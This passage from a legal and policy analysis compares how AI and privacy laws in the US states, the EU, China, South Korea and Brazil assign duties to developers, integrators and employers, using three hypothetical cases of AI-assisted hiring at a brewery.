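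The law would work badly in the pasted-CVs case. It would apply, because the ranking is a simplified output and the manager relied on nothing else for about 50 applicants. The brewery would have needed an independent bias audit before the manager typed the request, but employers don't commission audits of chat assistants they bought for emails. Nobody outside the brewery would know that the law applied. The two other cases are easier to police, because an inspector could ask the supplier of a filter or hiring agent for its customer list.

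The same weakness could appear in Colorado, where an employer must first decide whether an output materially influenced a decision, and in the EU, where providers classify their own systems. Unlike New York's rules, however, Colorado's draft rules would presume influence in many cases, and the EU's AI Act bases the classification partly on public marketing material.

### Which definitions have decided a case

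The table covers the cases above. "Avoided" means that the case ended, or has so far proceeded, without a ruling on the definition.

| Definition | Case | What happened to it | Tested on a general-purpose model or system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data in training posts | Meta, Cologne | Carried the case into the GDPR; Meta conceded it | Yes |
| Personal data inside the model | Meta, Cologne | Avoided; the court weighed the risk of memorisation | No |
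| Personal data in false outputs | noyb's complaints against OpenAI | Raised, with no court ruling on it in the cases above | No |
| Controller, for training | Meta, Cologne | Carried; not in dispute | Yes |
| Controller, for what a user prompts | X's Grok images, Ireland | Under inquiry | Not yet |
| Purpose limitation | Meta, Cologne | Avoided; not a focus of the claim | No |
| Legal ground for training | OpenAI, Rome | Avoided; the regulator lacked competence | Only in Cologne, on summary review |
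| Automated decision | Hamburg's card refusals | Carried the duty to explain | No |
| Agent of an employer | *Mobley v. Workday* | Carried the claim past dismissal | No |
| Developer, deployer, consequential decision | xAI against Colorado | Avoided; the legislature replaced the act | No |
| Automated employment decision tool | New York City | Employers mostly decide for themselves | No |

These definitions have decided cases only when the facts resembled older ones, as when a financial company refused a card or a social network reused posts it held. The table does not include "processor", even though the developer's contract assigns it that role in the pasted-CVs case. None of the decided cases tested whether a company that supplies a general chat assistant still counts as a processor when a customer uses the assistant to judge people.

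## What definitions have been tried or proposed instead?

Several legislatures have written AI laws that base duties on facts such as how much computation went into a model, whether the public can chat with it, or what someone meant to do with it, rather than on whether a company is a controller or a processor. These facts may be easier to establish than who decided the purposes and means of processing.

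### Duties based on size

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train the largest models. It defines a "foundation model" as one that has a broad training set, suits a wide range of distinctive tasks and is "designed for generality of output". A foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

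Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report with each new release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A company whose group earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Only these larger companies face the act's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

New York and Illinois have copied most of this. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, repeats California's definitions almost word for word but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalty for a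 first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The governor signed it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts together as a de facto national standard.

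These definitions settle who is responsible before anyone has used the model, but they don't help the brewery's 60 applicants. All three acts are about catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. The hiring agent sent 57 refusals with little oversight, but refusing someone a job doesn't fall into any of these categories.

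The acts don't cover the maker of the CV filter either, even if it fine-tunes a frontier model. The computing power used in the original training counts towards the model's total, but in California and New York a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The word "deploy" can also mislead readers who know other AI laws. In Colorado and the EU, the brewery is the deployer because it uses the system on people, whereas in these three acts the developer deploys a model by making it available to somebody else.

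The transparency report could still help in the pasted-CVs case because it must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A regulator in Colorado or Europe could compare it with the developer's contract and website, which recommends the assistant for human resources. The acts keep the idea of a purpose only as something the developer has to disclose.

California's Department of Technology must also recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's thresholds, considering among other things whether outsiders can check who is covered. New York's regulator will publish a list of the large developers that have filed the disclosure statement the act requires, whereas New York City's hiring-tool law provides for no such list.

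A size threshold makes sense for catastrophic risk if the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. It would be a poor test for hiring tools, because a small model can rank CVs as unfairly as a large one. The three acts avoid the problems of the terms borrowed from privacy law mainly because they regulate a different harm.

### Duties based on conversation

Colorado adopted a second AI act in May 2026, two weeks after its act on decision-making technology. It covers publicly accessible AI systems that primarily simulate human conversation (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). An "operator" is anyone who develops such a service and makes it publicly available, or who offers it to a consumer. From 1 January 2027, operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI, estimate users' ages, and have a protocol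 for conversations about suicide. They must also shield minors from sexual content and from statements that simulate emotional dependence. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* adds that a chatbot's answers may not be presented as equivalent to a licensed professional's services.

Applying this act does not require identifying a decision, a purpose or a controller, but the act protects the person in the conversation, who in the pasted-CVs case is the manager. The draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law published in August treat a service as public even if users pay for it, but exclude internal workforce tools behind a login. The developer would therefore probably have no duty to the manager for the brewery's licensed assistant. If the manager used a personal account, the developer would have to disclose that the assistant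 is not human, which the manager already knows. The applicants never talk to the assistant or the CV filter, so the act does not protect them in either case.

The act might help applicants in the hiring-agent case. Someone who exchanges messages with the agent about an interview could easily believe that a person at the brewery is replying. But the agent spends most of its time searching, comparing and booking, so it probably does not "primarily" simulate conversation.

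The exceptions again depend on what a tool is for. The House's April version, Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), listed eleven. They included tools "primarily designed and marketed" for business purposes such as productivity, and tools that a business uses only internally. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) added a twelfth, for features inside other software that are not designed to simulate companionship. The Senate amended the bill again before passing it but still classified chatbots by their design. In July the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) asked the attorney general to clarify the exemption for services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic".

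A general assistant could fall under only one of Colorado's two acts. If the developer forbids using the assistant for any consequential decision and markets it accordingly, it may not be decision-making technology. It is still a conversational service if the public can use it and no exception applies.

### Duties based on intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as inciting people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, is not enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate.

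Under this test, if the software in the three hiring cases marked down applicants who had lost a year to illness, nobody broke the act unless somebody meant it to do so. The warehouse manager wanted a shortlist, the integrator wanted a product that sells, and the HR director wanted a supervisor by March. The answer would change if HR had written the job requirements to keep out older applicants. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the applicants could not sue under it and would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

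A definition based on intent can apply to any tool, because a person can mean to discriminate using a spreadsheet or a language model. But it works poorly for general-purpose models, because the more a ranking of job applicants depends on training not aimed at hiring, the less likely it is that anybody intended the result.

The Texas act also amended the state's privacy statute so that a processor's duty to help the controller keep data secure expressly covers personal data handled by an AI system. The amendment is useful only where it is clear which company is the processor.

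### China, South Korea and Brazil

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, designate the responsible company in advance. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Where personal information is involved, Article 9 makes the service provider responsible as a "personal information handler", the Chinese counterpart of a controller. China's 2021 privacy law defines a handler as whoever independently decides the purposes and methods of processing, but the Measures impose a handler's duties on the provider without requiring a finding that it makes those decisions.

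If the brewery were in China and its assistant were such a public service, the developer would be responsible for the 60 CVs even though it had not asked for them. The brewery would still be a handler under the privacy law because it decided to rank the applicants. A rejected applicant could approach either company, and Article 11 requires the provider to deal with requests for access, correction and deletion. The Measures also require providers to take steps against discrimination, including on grounds of health, when they select training data and design algorithms.

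The uncertainty is instead about what counts as "the public". The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. An integrator that sells its CV filter only to employers could argue that it is exempt, and so could the company that runs the hiring agent. The developer of a widely sold assistant would find that harder to argue.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines an "affected person" as someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly affects. The term can include job applicants, and hiring is one of the fields in which the act treats AI as "high-impact". Under the act's principles, affected persons should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI's final result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible.

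Most of the act's duties fall on "AI business operators", who either develop and provide AI or offer products and services that use it. The integrator is an operator in the screening-product and hiring-agent cases, and must manage risks, provide for human oversight and plan how to explain results. The brewery only receives a service, so it is a "user" with hardly any duties. The applicant therefore has a recognised interest, but the company that rejected them has no matching obligation under this act. For that, the applicant would need to rely on South Korea's privacy law, which has given people rights against fully automated decisions since 2024, so it would again matter whether the decision was fully automated.

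Brazil's bill 2338/2023 would also impose duties on the employer. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025. The bill's original text called an organisation that uses AI an *operador*, which was confusing because Brazil's data protection law uses that word for a processor. The brewery would have been the *operador* of the AI system and the *controlador* of the CVs. The Senate's version calls such an organisation an *aplicador*.

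The Senate's text treats a system as high-risk if someone uses it for a listed purpose, such as screening and evaluating job applicants. In the pasted-CVs case, the manager's request would probably make the system high-risk, regardless of the developer's policy or marketing. The 60 applicants could then ask the brewery for an explanation, contest the result and request human review. This would close the gap that the EU's AI Act leaves when a developer consistently excludes hiring. But one employee's request would give the brewery duties it had not prepared for, as it would under the broad reading of the AI Act's rule about changed purposes.

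The table shows who would owe the rejected applicants something under each text.

| Text | Fact that triggers the duties | Pasted CVs | Screening product | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Computation used in training | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Colorado's chatbot act | Conversation with the public | Nobody | Nobody | Perhaps the agent's supplier, to applicants who exchange messages with it |
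| Texas | Intent | Anyone who meant to discriminate | Anyone who meant to discriminate | Anyone who meant to discriminate |
| China | Offering a generative service to the public | Developer, alongside the brewery under privacy law | Brewery under privacy law; integrator only if it serves the public | Brewery under privacy law; integrator only if it serves the public |
| South Korea | Supplying AI | Developer, if the assistant counts as high-impact | Integrator | Integrator |
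| Brazil, Senate text | Use in hiring | Brewery | Brewery and integrator | Brewery and integrator |

### Assigning duties by control

Scholars have proposed more flexible replacements. Teichmann suggests four principles for dividing duties among the companies in an AI supply chain. A company's responsibility should increase with its control over the relevant part of the system, its ability to foresee the harm, how much it benefits, and its ability to prevent the harm. If it is unclear whether a model's original developer or a company that fine-tuned it should fix a problem, one would ask who controls that aspect of the model and can change it.

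These principles work well for the CV filter. The integrator wrote the fixed instructions and set the pass mark, knows that employers use the scores to reject people, earns money from the product and can test it. It should therefore have to check whether the filter marks people down for gaps in employment. The brewery controls whether a recruiter opens the second folder, so it should have to make sure that somebody does. Neither conclusion depends on who is a processor. The model developer has the narrower task of telling the integrator what it knows about the model's weaknesses.

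In the pasted-CVs case, the four principles support different answers. The developer is best able to test how its assistant ranks people, but it has no control over what the manager types. Its HR marketing suggests it could foresee the ranking, while its acceptable use policy suggests it tried to prevent it. The brewery controlled the use and benefited from it, but could not have found a bias in the model. Teichmann does not rank the principles, so a regulator would have to weigh them case by case. The GDPR's factual test already requires much the same, although here the regulator would be weighing more relevant facts.

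The same approach can divide a single duty among several companies. According to Teichmann, a high-risk system is accurate only if the developer trains a sound model, the integrator tests it for the particular use, and the deploying organisation monitors the results. This division depends on companies passing information down the chain. Colorado's draft rule on midstream developers would require some of this, but only for documents that already exist. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Hacker, Engel and Mauer went further, suggesting that companies in the chain be given access to one another's information under a system modelled partly on pre-trial discovery in US courts.

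This kind of access would help the brewery explain a score of 52. It would help less with the "accountability horizon" that Cobbe and colleagues describe, because a company still has to know whom to ask. Shared duties also create a risk that each company will tell the applicant the problem lies with another. The GDPR addresses this for joint controllers by letting people exercise their rights against any of them. A new scheme would need a similar rule, or at least a single company that must answer the applicant and get the information from the others. The employer is the obvious choice because it is the only company in the chain that the applicant knows.

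Unlike these, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal for binding purposes would restrict the model itself, not just allocate duties among the companies that handle it.

### Liability instead of roles

Another approach is to focus less on assigning duties in advance and more on making someone pay for harm afterwards. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. As Teichmann describes its main rule, if a company had broken a duty in the AI Act meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court would have presumed that the breach caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. This would have helped applicants, who can rarely prove why software ranked them low. But the rule would still have depended on roles, because claimants would first have had to show that the company had a duty, and its duties depend on whether it is a provider or a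 deployer.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to replacing roles, at least for suppliers. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, expressly includes software, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective medical AI could claim compensation without having to address the purposes and means of processing. But a rejected job applicant gains little, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, not a lost chance of a job.

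Under the GDPR, a person can claim damages, including for non-material harm such as distress, from a controller or processor that broke the regulation, though the claim still depends on deciding who the controller was. Discrimination law has the best record so far, since it has let Mobley's claim against Workday proceed, but the applicants in that case still have to prove that the software affected them. The Senate's version of the Brazilian bill would ease that burden by having judges shift it to the other side where the victim is in a weak position or the system is too opaque.

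Liability has another limit in hiring. A person hit by a driverless car knows that something happened and roughly who was involved, but most of the 54 people the manager rejected received a standard letter and have no reason to suspect that a chat assistant was used. They cannot claim anything until someone tells them, so a liability rule would still need a duty to inform them and a company responsible for doing so.

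### The case for keeping the old terms

Defenders of the privacy terms say their breadth is deliberate. A GDPR recital states that the protection of people should be technologically neutral and should not depend on the techniques used. A definition tied to a technology can become outdated quickly, which is why California's legislature built a yearly review into SB 53. The definition of "controller", by contrast, has hardly changed since 1995.

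Search engines are the best example in the defenders' favour. In 2010 a Spanish man complained that searching for his name on Google brought up 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property. Google had not written the notices, did not know what was in them and treated personal data like any other text on the page. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice concluded in 2013 that a search engine operator was not normally a controller of the data on the pages it indexed. The Court disagreed in *Google Spain* (2014), holding that the operator decides the purposes and means of its own activity, which is separate from the newspaper's and can affect a person's privacy more than the original page does.

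The Court also limited Google's duties to its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so Google did not have to check every page before indexing it. In practice, it has to remove results when somebody makes a justified request. Teichmann's principles of control and capability would lead to a similar result, but the Court reached it by interpreting the old definition. A court could likewise hold that the developer of a chat assistant is a controller for the way its model evaluates people, and limit its duties to testing the model and correcting faults, while the brewery answers individual applicants.

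The example also shows how long it can take for a court to clarify a definition. The ruling came 19 years after the directive it interpreted, and by then search engines had been part of daily life for well over a decade. It also depended on a complaint surviving every procedural objection, whereas the Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine without ruling on the substance. Later clarification does little for people who lose a job in the meantime.

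A search engine has one operator, which runs every step from copying the page to displaying the result, and the complainant could see the result by typing in his own name. In the pasted-CVs case, by contrast, the developer trained the model and the brewery supplied the CVs and used the ranking. A ruling on either company would leave part of the other's role undecided. The applicants also cannot reproduce the ranking.
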